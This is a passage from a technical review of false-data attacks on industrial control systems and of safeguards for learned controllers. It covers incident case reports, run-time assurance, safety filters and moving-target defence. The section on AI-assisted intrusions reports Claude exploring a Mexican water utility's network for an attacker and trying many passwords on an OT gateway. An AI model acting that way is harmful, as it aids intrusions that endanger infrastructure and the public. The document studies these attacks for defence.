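Europe's Galileo satellites offer a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational in July 2025. It lets receivers verify the data in Galileo's messages, such as satellite orbits and clock corrections.

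The satellite sends each message with a short tag computed with a secret key, and publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver, which has stored the message and tag, recomputes the tag with the published key and compares it with the stored one. An attacker can't compute a valid tag before the key is published, and by then the receiver no longer accepts new tags made with it.

The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators create the keys as a chain in which

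Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ),

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. They then publish the keys in the opposite order to that in which they made them. A receiver can apply H repeatedly to a new key until it reaches an earlier one that it already trusts. The chain starts from a root key with an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver checks against a public key.

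A valid tag proves that the data came from Galileo unchanged, but not that the signal arrived directly from the satellite. Someone who records genuine signals and retransmits them also retransmits valid tags. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to a measured distance without changing the data. The receiver also needs an independent clock accurate to within roughly half a minute, since otherwise an attacker could forge tags with keys that are already public.

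OSNMA therefore makes some kinds of spoofing much harder, but it can't prevent jamming and doesn't authenticate GPS. It also doesn't authenticate the messages that other systems build from satellite positions. An AIS broadcast, for example, contains no proof that the ship computed its position from authenticated signals, so the terminal would have to trust the ship's equipment.

### Backup clocks, inertial sensors and radar

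A site that needs only the time can keep its own clock and use satellites to correct it. A quartz clock that is off by one part in a million drifts by 86 milliseconds a day, while an atomic clock that is off by one part in 100 billion drifts by less than a microsecond. The atomic clock can bridge an outage of several hours, or even a day, if the equipment tolerates an error of that size. But the site has to detect spoofing before it adjusts the clock to the false signal.

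For longer outages, operators need another source of time. One candidate is eLoran, which uses strong radio signals from stations on land. According to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), the British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve it as an input for commercial ships' navigation systems. The foundation has long campaigned for such backups, so its support isn't independent evidence that the system will work well.

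Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, but their errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error a, the position error after t seconds is ½at². An error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Such a sensor could reveal a sudden jump in a truck's reported position, but it couldn't replace satellites for the 40 minutes of a typical episode at sea. Wheel sensors or markers on the ground would help, but a false signal that drifts slowly can still distort the combined estimate, as the recorded drives in the section on testbeds showed.

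Radar is a stronger check because it measures a ship's position from shore and doesn't depend on what the ship reports. A similar method for aircraft is multilateration, in which several ground stations compare when they receive an aircraft's broadcast. This locates the transmitter even if the position in the message is false. Barometric altitude is another check for aircraft, because false satellite signals don't affect a barometer. Lo and colleagues recommend looking for sudden changes in the gap between barometric and satellite altitude.

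EASA and EUROCONTROL want to optimise the existing network of ground beacons so that aircraft can navigate without satellites, and to amend European rules that restrict conventional navigation. When the Baltic captain's autopilot stopped working, he fell back on steering by hand with a magnetic compass, which took an extra person and was less precise. A highly automated terminal may have no equally quick backup, so it could still come to a standstill after detecting a false position unless radar or other sensors can supply the correct one.

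## Case reports of intrusions into control systems and their data

Reports on real intrusions show what attackers have done with access to a working plant, which simulations and testbeds have to assume. Some attackers falsified readings, some sent their own commands, and many only made data unavailable. False readings can cause an AI controller to make wrong decisions, missing data leave it without the inputs it needs, and an intruder's own commands bypass it.

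The first section listed six places where false data can get in. The satellite interference in the previous section is the main example of a falsified physical signal. Intruders have also reached devices, network links, suppliers and, in one case, the software that engineers use for calculations.

### Devices and operator displays

The Stuxnet worm is the classic case of false readings. Researchers discovered it in 2010, but attackers had used it as early as 2009, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. It made industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz plant damage the centrifuges that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed recorded readings from normal operation. Staff could see that centrifuges were breaking, but not why. A learned controller or anomaly detector that received only those readings couldn't have identified the cause either.

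Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) relays a CNN report of a simpler case, in which intruders changed the fuel levels that storage tank gauges at US petrol stations showed to operators. The gauges were reachable over the internet without a password. Officials reported no physical damage. They suspected hackers linked to Iran, but the intruders left so little forensic evidence that the US government may never establish who they were.

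Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes a similar campaign against US government facilities, water systems and energy companies since at least March 2026. The FBI found manipulated data on control-room displays in this campaign too.

How such a falsification would affect an AI controller depends on where the controller gets its data. If the intruder changes only what appears on the screen, a controller that reads the sensor directly still gets the true value. If the intruder changes the gauge itself, a planner that schedules fuel deliveries might send a truck to a full tank instead of an empty one. It is unclear from the public accounts which of the two happened in each case.

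Poland's internal security agency disclosed in May 2026 that attackers had broken into water treatment facilities in five towns during 2025 and, in some cases, changed equipment settings, which put the water supply at risk. An AI controller with untampered sensor data could in principle have detected such a change, because the process would no longer have responded to commands as expected.

In 2017, intruders placed malware called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the process. They are the last safeguard and shut the process down when, for example, a pressure becomes dangerous. The intruders apparently made a mistake, because some of the safety controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the malware.

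The previous sections treated interlocks as a limit on the harm that a misled controller can do. Triton is a reason to ask who can reprogram an interlock, because even a safety component that engineers designed and tested separately offers little protection if an intruder on the plant network can change its program.

### Network links

In April 2026 a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. His transmitter impersonated one of the railway's devices, and the trains made an emergency stop, as they should for a real alarm. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's overview, the system had been in service for 19 years and its operator had apparently never changed the parameters that identify a legitimate device.

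The logs let staff trace the alarm to a device that nobody had assigned for duty that day. They confirmed that the device wasn't missing, concluded that somebody had probably cloned it, and called the police.

The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid used false commands. In December 2015 intruders took over operators' workstations at regional power companies and opened circuit breakers. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that 250,000 people were affected, although it confuses the attack with Stuxnet. Staff restored power within hours, largely by operating substation switches by hand. A year later, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour because of malware that could itself send commands to switching equipment.

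These blackouts did not depend on false measurements. An intruder who can open a breaker directly does not need to feed a controller false data to get it opened, which is probably one reason elaborate data falsification is so rare in recorded cases. Falsification becomes more attractive when the intruder can reach a data feed but not the equipment, as an outside haulier can at the invented container terminal.

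### Trusted partners in the Polish attacks

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the purpose as entirely destructive and compares the attacks to arson.

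At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the devices that connect each site to the regional grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. The attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation. According to the report, losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

In this case, an AI controller that balances many such sites would have lost 30 data feeds within a day. Missing data is easier to recognise than a plausible false value, but the controller still has to handle it. If it fills the gaps with each site's last reading, it will use the morning's wind readings to plan for the rest of the day.

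Security software at the large plant, which supplied heat to almost half a million customers, blocked the data-destroying malware, and the heat stayed on. Suspicious activity in the plant's network dated back to March 2025, and somebody had shown particular interest in its industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruders carried out the December attack. If they did, they had about nine months to study the plant. A learned controller would need to train longer to detect such a patient attacker, according to Rani and Franceschetti's result.

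More details of an attack on a second, smaller plant emerged only in August. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that the attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The plant heats the homes of 50,000 people, and its operators reacted quickly enough that no homes lost heat. Recovery began at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network, according to The Hacker News (2026).

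*Hackers Cross From IT to OT Through a Private APN in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) describes how intruders broke into a wind farm and then crossed a private mobile network that the regional grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. The network's configuration let any device communicate with any other, so the wind farm had a path to a heating plant that it had no reason to communicate with.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. It surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that the same configuration was common in Poland, and it believes that other countries use it widely too. An assurance case that treats a feed as protected because it travels over a private network would therefore need evidence about what else is connected to that network.

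### Suppliers and freight companies

An intrusion at a supplier with many customers could expose all of them at once. Itron, which sells smart meters to more than 7,700 utilities in 100 countries, discovered an intrusion into its networks in April 2026. It said that operations continued and that it had found no access to customer data. If the intruder had been able to alter meter data, a utility's readings from thousands of apparently independent meters would all have come from one corrupted source.

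The best-known incidents in ports and freight made data unavailable. In July 2023, ransomware stopped the system that manages container terminals in the Japanese port of Nagoya, suspending container handling for more than two days. Kintetsu World Express, a Japanese freight company, took systems at its Singapore subsidiary offline after an intrusion on 15 May 2026. The disruption affected air exports and warehouses there, and operations were back to normal by 20 May. There were no public reports of falsified cargo data in either case.

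A cyberattack on the Australian sugar producer Mackay Sugar in June 2026 shows how far such an outage can spread through a supply chain. Two mills stopped crushing and hauling cane, and many growers were advised to stop harvesting. Two days later, one mill resumed limited manual operation, but only with cane that growers had already cut, because the supply and logistics systems were still down. All three of the company's mills were running again by 26 June.

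Criminals can also profit from accurate logistics data. Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers used stolen access to computer systems at the port of Antwerp to find containers with hidden drugs and collect them before the legitimate owners did. Kaspersky ICS CERT now regards cyberattacks aimed at physically stealing goods from transport and logistics companies as an emerging trend. A thief who wants a container has a reason to leave the terminal running normally, so a small falsification, such as a changed collection record, is more plausible in theft than in sabotage. The published cases don't establish that anyone has aimed such a falsification at a learned planner.

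### Corrupted engineering calculations

The nearest historical parallel to an attack on a controller's training is fast16, a sabotage program whose main components date from 2005. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes how the malware altered running engineering software so that calculations were slightly and systematically wrong. The likely targets include three programs for tasks such as crash simulation, structural analysis and modelling the movement of water.

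An engineer who suspects a wrong result would normally repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 could spread through a facility's network, so the second computer might produce the same wrong answer. A site that trains a controller on one server and validates it on another in the same network has the same weakness.

The errors appeared only in certain calculations. Symantec later found three mechanisms for corrupting the results, according to Help Net Security. One acted only in simulations of materials under the extreme compression found in nuclear weapons, and another affected a calculation used only for high explosives. An ordinary test problem would have given the right answer, much as a controller with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears.

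SentinelLABS names no victim and no machine that failed because of fast16, so its practical effect is unknown. The discovery does show that somebody built working tools for this kind of sabotage two decades ago. Someone uploaded one component to a public malware database nearly ten years before SentinelLABS published its analysis, but almost none of the antivirus engines there recognised it.

Fast16 targeted human engineers by corrupting their software. There is no public case of this happening to a learned controller, but the same kind of corruption could go further there before anyone checked the results, because a training run uses millions of simulated outcomes and produces a policy that nobody can check line by line.

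### Intrusions assisted by AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked the industrial security company Dragos to analyse the intrusion at the utility.

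Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI models. The attacker entered a utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the operational side, which it identified as important and treated as a promising target. The attacker had shown no interest in operational technology (OT) until then.

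Claude researched the product's documentation and tried many passwords to get through, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational systems, and the attacker did not falsify any readings or move any valves.

Dragos concludes that the models made OT more visible to an attacker already inside the office network but contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment. Dragos also estimates that the models cut programming work from days or weeks to hours. The estimate is an expert's comparison with earlier intrusions, since nobody measured how long the same attacker would have taken without AI.

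Dragos argues that operators need to monitor their industrial networks as well as try to prevent intrusions. This advice needs some discounting because Dragos sells such monitoring. It may well be right, but in Monterrey a decent password was enough prevention.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first confirmed cases of attacks involving AI agents on 24 November 2026. NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. They exploited familiar problems such as weak passwords and known software flaws, and could switch to another method when a defence stopped them. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure.

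The first statement described every known attack as successful. Two days later the count was five attacks, four of them successful, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. The unsuccessful attack may have surfaced after the first statement. Three of the five attacks targeted critical infrastructure operators, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified as electricity, water and telecommunications providers. Pplware's *Suíça confirma primeiros ciberataques com IA a infraestruturas críticas* adds that two of those three led to intrusions, without significantly disrupting services.

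All the Swiss accounts concern IT systems, and none mentions access to control equipment or falsified operational data. The NCSC also reports that the number of such agents accessible over the internet has almost doubled since October, but this figure counts available tools, some of which security testers use legitimately, not attacks.

### Knowledge of the process

Damaging a plant takes different skills from breaking into it. In their review of the second quarter of 2026, Kaspersky researchers described many recent attempts to attack industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy." Help Net Security's article on the review describes knowledge of the machinery as scarce among attackers and illustrates this with two attacks on Israeli targets.

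At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system so that liquid refrigerant destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The change was easy to make, but the intruder had to know enough refrigeration engineering to see that it would destroy the machines. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and the part that was supposed to manipulate the plant was unfinished.

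In Monterrey, AI supplied part of the missing knowledge by telling an attacker without OT experience which server mattered. According to Help Net Security's article, this is a sign that the knowledge gap is starting to close. But recognising an industrial gateway depends more on knowing the market for industrial software than on knowing how a particular pumping station behaves. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps inexperienced attackers find a way to a plant, but there is little evidence on whether it helps them damage one.

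The second gap could also narrow. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, worries in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that AI can take in public technical drawings and process manuals and teach almost anyone about control loops. Kaspersky expects that the plant problems industrial companies now submit to public models will eventually help attackers. Both claims are forecasts. The models used in Monterrey were those available at the turn of the year, so Dragos's assessment of what AI can contribute will quickly become outdated.

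Attackers need less process knowledge when they only want to stop something. The student in Taiwan needed details of the radio system, but the railway's own emergency procedure then stopped the trains. A learned controller could also reduce the knowledge an attacker needs by turning a crude false report into a harmful action, as one did at the simulated Cologne junction. If this holds for real systems, the shortage of expert attackers protects AI controllers less than it has protected compressors.

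### Counting the attacks

The published totals differ by several orders of magnitude because they count different things:

| Who counts | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall Security Solutions | 57 in 2025 | Cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide |
| Kaspersky ICS CERT | 163 in April–June 2026 | Incidents that victims confirmed publicly |
| Cato Networks | More than 235,000 in September–November 2025 | Automated requests to read data from industrial devices on the internet |

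TechTarget quotes the Waterfall figure without defining physical impact, and the total could change a great deal depending on the definition. A destroyed compressor clearly counts, but a factory that sends its workers home because ransomware has disabled the office computers might count too. Without a breakdown of the 57 by kind, the figure can't be used to estimate how often attackers manipulate a physical process.

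Kaspersky's 163 incidents include thefts of data and outages of office systems. Its overview describes only five in detail as attacks on control systems, and two of these, in Sweden and Poland, took place in 2025. The overview therefore lists an incident under the quarter in which the victim or a government confirmed it, which can be a year after the attack. Cato's figure measures background noise. The company found attempts to change values as well as read them, all from one machine.

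All three companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when the threat looks large. This doesn't necessarily inflate their totals. A vendor that counts only public cases will miss every incident that a victim conceals, and 57 attacks worldwide in a year is hardly alarming. Vendors have more freedom to emphasize the threat when they explain trends than when they count attacks. For example, Dragos reports that several groups now map control loops inside the plants they enter, and interprets this as a sign that the groups have been told to prepare for action.

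### No confirmed attack on a deployed AI controller

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker misleading a deployed AI controller through its data. As far as the public accounts show, none of the incidents above involved an AI controller. The Polish turbine, the Taiwanese trains and the Israeli refrigeration system all ran on conventional automation. In Monterrey and Switzerland, the attackers used AI as a tool.

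This absence is weak evidence of safety, partly because there are few targets. Attackers who want to disrupt a port today will almost always encounter conventional software.

Investigators may also lack the data to recognise such an attack. In Poland, the attackers reset the compromised network devices at the wind and solar farms, and CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* notes that investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. A misled AI controller would be harder still to investigate, because investigators would need the inputs it received for each decision, the exact version of its policy, and an independent record of what was happening in the plant. Without that independent record, they could not tell a good decision from a bad one based on false data.

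Staff may not suspect an attack. Operators at the second Polish plant first attributed the shutdown to a contractor's mistake during maintenance over Christmas, Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said in remarks reported by The Record. Investigators took more than three months to find the actual cause. With a learned controller, staff can even more easily blame a mistake by the model, and retraining it might remove the symptom without anyone looking for an intruder.

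Disclosure is slow even when an operator knows what happened. The Swedish government revealed an attempted attack on a heating plant about a year after it took place. Companies have commercial reasons to stay silent, and governments sometimes withhold details because of an investigation.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence can prove. Let N be the number of AI controllers in service, p the chance that someone misleads a given controller through its data in a year, and q the chance that such an attack is noticed, correctly explained and published. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year without a single public case is

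(1 − pq)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Npq).

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 such controllers, that attackers mislead 2% of them each year and that 5% of these attacks become public. There would be four attacks in an average year, and an 82% chance of hearing about none in a given year. With 2,000 controllers and the same percentages, that chance would fall to about 14%. In a few years, with more controllers in use, a lack of public reports would therefore be much stronger evidence that attacks are rare, provided that operators had started to keep the necessary records and publish what they found.

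## Safeguards around the controller and how well they have been tested

An operator who cannot check a learned controller line by line can still put a simpler component between it and the machinery. The controller proposes an action, and the component passes the action on only if it is safe. If engineers have checked that component thoroughly, the controller can make an error or act on false data without causing the accident that the component guards against.

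### Bounding an untrusted controller

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its main attraction, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), is that the safeguard does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can verify the safeguard once and keep it when they retrain or replace the controller. The paper adds that operators still need some confidence in the controller itself.

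The safeguard has to act before a limit is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A state therefore counts as safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on. Engineers use a model of the system to work out which states are safe, and the guarantee fails if the real system differs too much from the model.

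A collision avoidance system saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The incident did not test the system with an AI controller or falsified data.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation.

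*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching rule as the hardest part to design. If the monitor switches too late, the fallback cannot prevent the accident, but switching too early loses the benefit of the better controller. The paper's rule for self-driving vehicles computes the area the vehicle could reach in the near future. The fallback takes over if that area overlaps an obstacle or an area another vehicle could reach.

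A provably safe fallback can also be difficult to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a variant of the Simplex architecture that works with an unverified fallback. The monitor checks the fallback's plans while the system is running, so the monitor still has to be correct.

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently after it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes returning control to the neural controller and retraining it after its mistakes. This preserves more performance, but if false data caused the switch, the retraining could use that data too.

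### A tank with a level limit

Suppose the water in a tank must not rise above 5.0 metres. An AI controller opens and closes the inlet valve based on electricity prices, a demand forecast and readings from around the network. With the valve open, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute. A safety filter is a simple, separately checked component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. The tank's filter checks the level every five minutes using its own protected sensor, which is accurate to 0.1 metres.

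Between two checks the level can rise by 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 metre, and the reading r may be 0.1 metres too low. At the next check the level is therefore at most

r + 0.1 + 1.0,

which is within the limit if r ≤ 3.9. The filter needs only one rule: keep the valve closed when the reading is above 3.9 metres. An attacker could falsify the prices, the forecast and every other input to the AI controller, and the tank would still not overflow.

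If someone makes the filter's own sensor read 1.5 metres too low, a reading of 3.9 metres may mean that the water is at 5.4 metres. The tank is then already over its limit, but the filter still allows filling, which could add another metre before the next check. The filter is working as designed, but its guarantee no longer holds. A safety filter therefore needs its own protected measurement, because one false reading from an unprotected feed shared with the AI controller can cause errors in both.

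The operator could allow for a false reading by lowering the threshold to 2.4 metres. This would leave another 1.5 metres of the tank unused, and would still fail if the attacker changed the reading by 2 metres.

Even without an attack, the filter reduces the tank's usable capacity, because the controller cannot start filling when the level is above 3.9 metres. Checking every minute would raise this threshold to 4.7 metres and recover most of the lost capacity. The calculation also assumes that the valve closes when ordered and that no other pipe feeds the tank.

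### Control barrier functions

The tank's filter either allows filling or forbids it. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene more gradually. It is a function h(x) of the state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter requires

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t)),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For the tank, h is 5.0 minus the level. If γ is 0.5, the level may use up at most half of the remaining distance to the limit in one step, so from 4.0 metres it may rise to at most 4.5. If h starts out positive, it can never become negative. If the water is already above the limit, the inequality forces the excess to shrink.

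The filter then chooses the action u that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the controller's request u_des, by minimising ‖u − u_des‖². A safe request passes through unchanged. The filter works only if there is always an action that satisfies the inequality. Closing the valve is always enough for the tank, but a fast-moving crane may be unable to stop in time unless h depends on its speed.

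The inequality applies to the true state, but the filter has only an estimate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) therefore requires the action to be safe for every state consistent with the measurement, given a bound on the error. If the tank's level reads 4.0 metres with an error of up to 0.1 metres, the permitted rise falls from 0.50 to 0.45 metres. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) extends this approach, and *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) also assumes a known error bound. That assumption fails if an attacker can change the reading by any amount.

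Designing for larger errors can also make control worse. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves a guarantee for small errors and describes settings that strengthen it. But if these settings are too high, tiny changes in the state cause large swings in the controller's commands, which could wear out valves and motors in a real plant.

### Filters under attack

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) assumes a limit on the number of falsified sensors rather than on the size of the error. The attacker can change the readings of s out of p sensors by any amount, and the defender does not know which ones. For every possible group of p − s uncompromised sensors, the filter computes the states consistent with all their readings. It then looks for an action that is safe in all of these states.

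This can require fewer sensors than correcting the false readings. Fawzi and colleagues' method can recover the true state only if the remaining sensors still determine it when any 2s of the sensors are removed. Tan and colleagues' method requires the remaining sensors to determine the state when any s are removed, provided that any p − 2s sensors determine the quantities that matter for safety.

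An attacker might control one of the five sensors on a tank that has three level sensors and two thermometers. If the thermometers give different readings, either temperature could be correct. The majority of the level sensors still gives the correct level, so the filter can prevent an overflow without knowing the temperature.

That proof assumes a linear system and no measurement noise. *LQG Reference Tracking with Safety and Reachability Guarantees* (2021) allows for random noise and guarantees safety with a chosen probability, but the designer must list in advance which sets of sensors an attacker might control.

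*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extended the plausible-state method to bounded noise and tested it on a real drone. The drone had to stay inside a square six metres wide while flying a set route. Its filter received two copies of the position and speed estimates, and the researchers falsified one copy of the position by fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, scaling it down or shifting it.

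An ordinary safety filter kept the drone inside the permitted square only when the false data consisted of noise. In the other three tests, the drone left the square. When the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned and continued its route. The secure filter worked without identifying which copy of the data was false, because it chose commands that were safe for both. The drawback, seen in the test with a shifted position, was that the drone became more cautious on one side of the square.

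The trial is good evidence that an ordinary filter can fail when its measurements are false, but weaker evidence that the secure filter works. The two copies came from the same estimate, whereas two independent sets of sensors would disagree slightly even in normal operation. The researchers altered one of the copies in software, and only one measurement was false at a time. The proof also assumes that the filter can always find a safe command, which Tan and colleagues say is difficult to verify in general. When the filter found none, the drone received an order to stop moving.

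### Run-time monitoring in aviation

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out an architecture for functions too complex for conventional certification. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft but says it may also apply to aviation ground systems. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the components based on a draft of that edition. An input manager validates incoming data. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both. When the monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch hands control to a fallback recovery function. These components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's task would require.

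The safety components may use assured data directly, but unassured data must first pass through conditioning or consistency checks. These checks are sensible protection against faults, but they have the same weakness against an attacker as the residual test. False data can agree with everything the checks compare them with, so an unprotected feed remains unprotected after passing through an input manager.

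The draft also requires designers to check that every condition in which the complex function may operate is covered by a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, if the invented container terminal's fallback worked only in moderate wind, its AI planner would have to stop in a storm.

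### Verifying the neural network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that a neural controller will not give a forbidden command for any input in a chosen range, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tried.

Large neural networks are hard to verify. Many networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, then output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If both cases can occur within the chosen range of inputs, the verifier may have to consider each of them. With k such units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verification software can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the number it must check still grows exponentially with the number of units. A proof about the whole control loop must also cover the plant's response over many steps.

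*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. It recommends using a Simplex-style design to limit what the learned controller may do while the system is running.

A complete proof would not protect against false data either. Suppose engineers proved that the tank's neural controller never opens the valve at a reading above 3.9 metres. The proof would be correct, but the tank could still overflow if the reading was 1.5 metres too low.

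### Isolating suspect sensors

A filter can limit the harm from false data, but the plant will run better if the operator can find the false sensor and exclude it. Andersson and Dán identify the sensor by combining alarms with a map of which sensors contribute to which part of the state estimate. Their pendulum experiment, described in the section on testbeds, uses a pole on a simulated cart with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. The wheel sensor contributes to both the position and the speed estimate, so alarms on both suggest that it is the false one.

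The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that each sensor is under attack. Suppose the initial probability is 1%, and the detector raises an alarm 70% of the time during an attack and 5% of the time otherwise. After one alarm, the probability is

0.01 × 0.7 / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.12.

A second independent alarm raises the probability to 66%, and a third to 97%. In practice, alarms tend to come in runs, so Andersson and Dán's calculation also accounts for the previous alarm.

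If the result is uncertain, the controller can test the suspect sensor. It computes one estimate with the sensor and one without it, then chooses an action that should make their predictions differ as much as possible. The action must be safe whichever estimate is right. The next readings then help indicate which one is right.

The researchers ran each attack 50 times, and the controller had to keep the pole balanced for ten seconds in each run. Every rival method failed in every run, except under the shortest attack, which lasted half a second. One rival method ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on predictions. It failed because the predictions drifted, even though the researchers signalled the end of the attack to it. The researchers' own method did better, and probing helped most when the attack involved several sensors. The false readings had fixed offsets, so the experiment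 did not test an attacker who adapts to avoid alarms.

### Moving-target defence

Attackers who want to pass a consistency check need to know which reading belongs to which sensor. A moving-target defence keeps changing such details so that the attackers' knowledge goes out of date.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to power grids. Instruments called phasor measurement units send synchronised readings of voltage and current to a data concentrator, which forwards them to the control centre. In ROAM, the concentrator shuffles the sensors' labels before forwarding the readings, and the control centre restores the labels using a shared secret. It can also restore some labels by predicting what each sensor should report. A controller trained by reinforcement learning decides how many labels to shuffle and which method to use.

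In the three-meter water network, an attacker who adds 2 to the first branch and the main leaves the residual at zero. If shuffled labels cause the attacker to add 2 to both branches instead, the readings become 12, 7 and 15. The branches then add up to 19 while the main shows 15, and the residual rises to about 2.3, which can expose the attack.

Haider and colleagues measured how often false readings reached their intended sensors undetected and how far the recovered readings at those sensors were from the true ones. The table gives their results for a small simulated grid when the control centre relies only on the shared secret.

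| Labels shuffled | Undetected hits, secret safe | Error, secret safe | Undetected hits, secret stolen | Error, secret stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 31% | 30.6% | 31% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 58% | 46.2% | 62% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 48% | 17.9% | 77% |
| All | 0.9% | 21% | 5.5% | 100% |

When the secret was stolen, shuffling a fifth of the labels was worse than no defence. The error columns are just as important for a controller that uses the readings. Even when the secret was safe, shuffling some of the labels made the readings at the targeted sensors less accurate, although far fewer attacks went undetected.

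The trained version kept undetected hits below 3% in simulations of three grids, and below 2.6% against an attacker that learned to respond to the defence. On the medium-sized grid, however, this attacker increased the error from 32% to 58%. In a real-time test with one physical measurement unit and 18 virtual ones, the defence neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames (about 85%).

The main advantage of this approach is that it works with existing measurement units and their standard message format. However, it appears not to protect against readings altered before they reach the concentrator, because the control centre would restore the correct label to a false value. The defence also assumes that attackers cannot work out the labels from the readings within one data frame, which lasts 17 to 33 milliseconds.

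### Signatures, provenance and one-way links

A digital signature protects a message directly. The sensor's software computes a short fingerprint of the message and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. Small devices often use a method that needs less computation, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key.

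A signature shows who sent a reading, but the reading may still be false, as with the miscalibrated crane sensor in the first section. An intruder who steals the key can also sign anything. If a gateway signs for old sensors, the signature does not cover the link between the sensors and the gateway.

An attacker can resend an old message with its signature still valid, so the sender can include a counter and the time in each message to let the receiver reject repeated or late readings. Checking the time requires a reliable clock, which many sites set by satellite. Signatures do not prevent an attacker from blocking messages.

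A provenance record shows where data came from and what happened to them afterwards: which sensor produced a reading, which software processed it and which controllers learned from it. To make later changes visible, the operator can chain the entries:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the new entry and H is a function that computes a fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and all those after it. An intruder with full access could recompute the whole chain, so the operator has to keep copies of recent fingerprints somewhere else.

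Provenance records are especially useful after an attack, because they show which data to remove from the archive and which controllers to retrain. However, the chain also preserves any record that was false when someone entered it.

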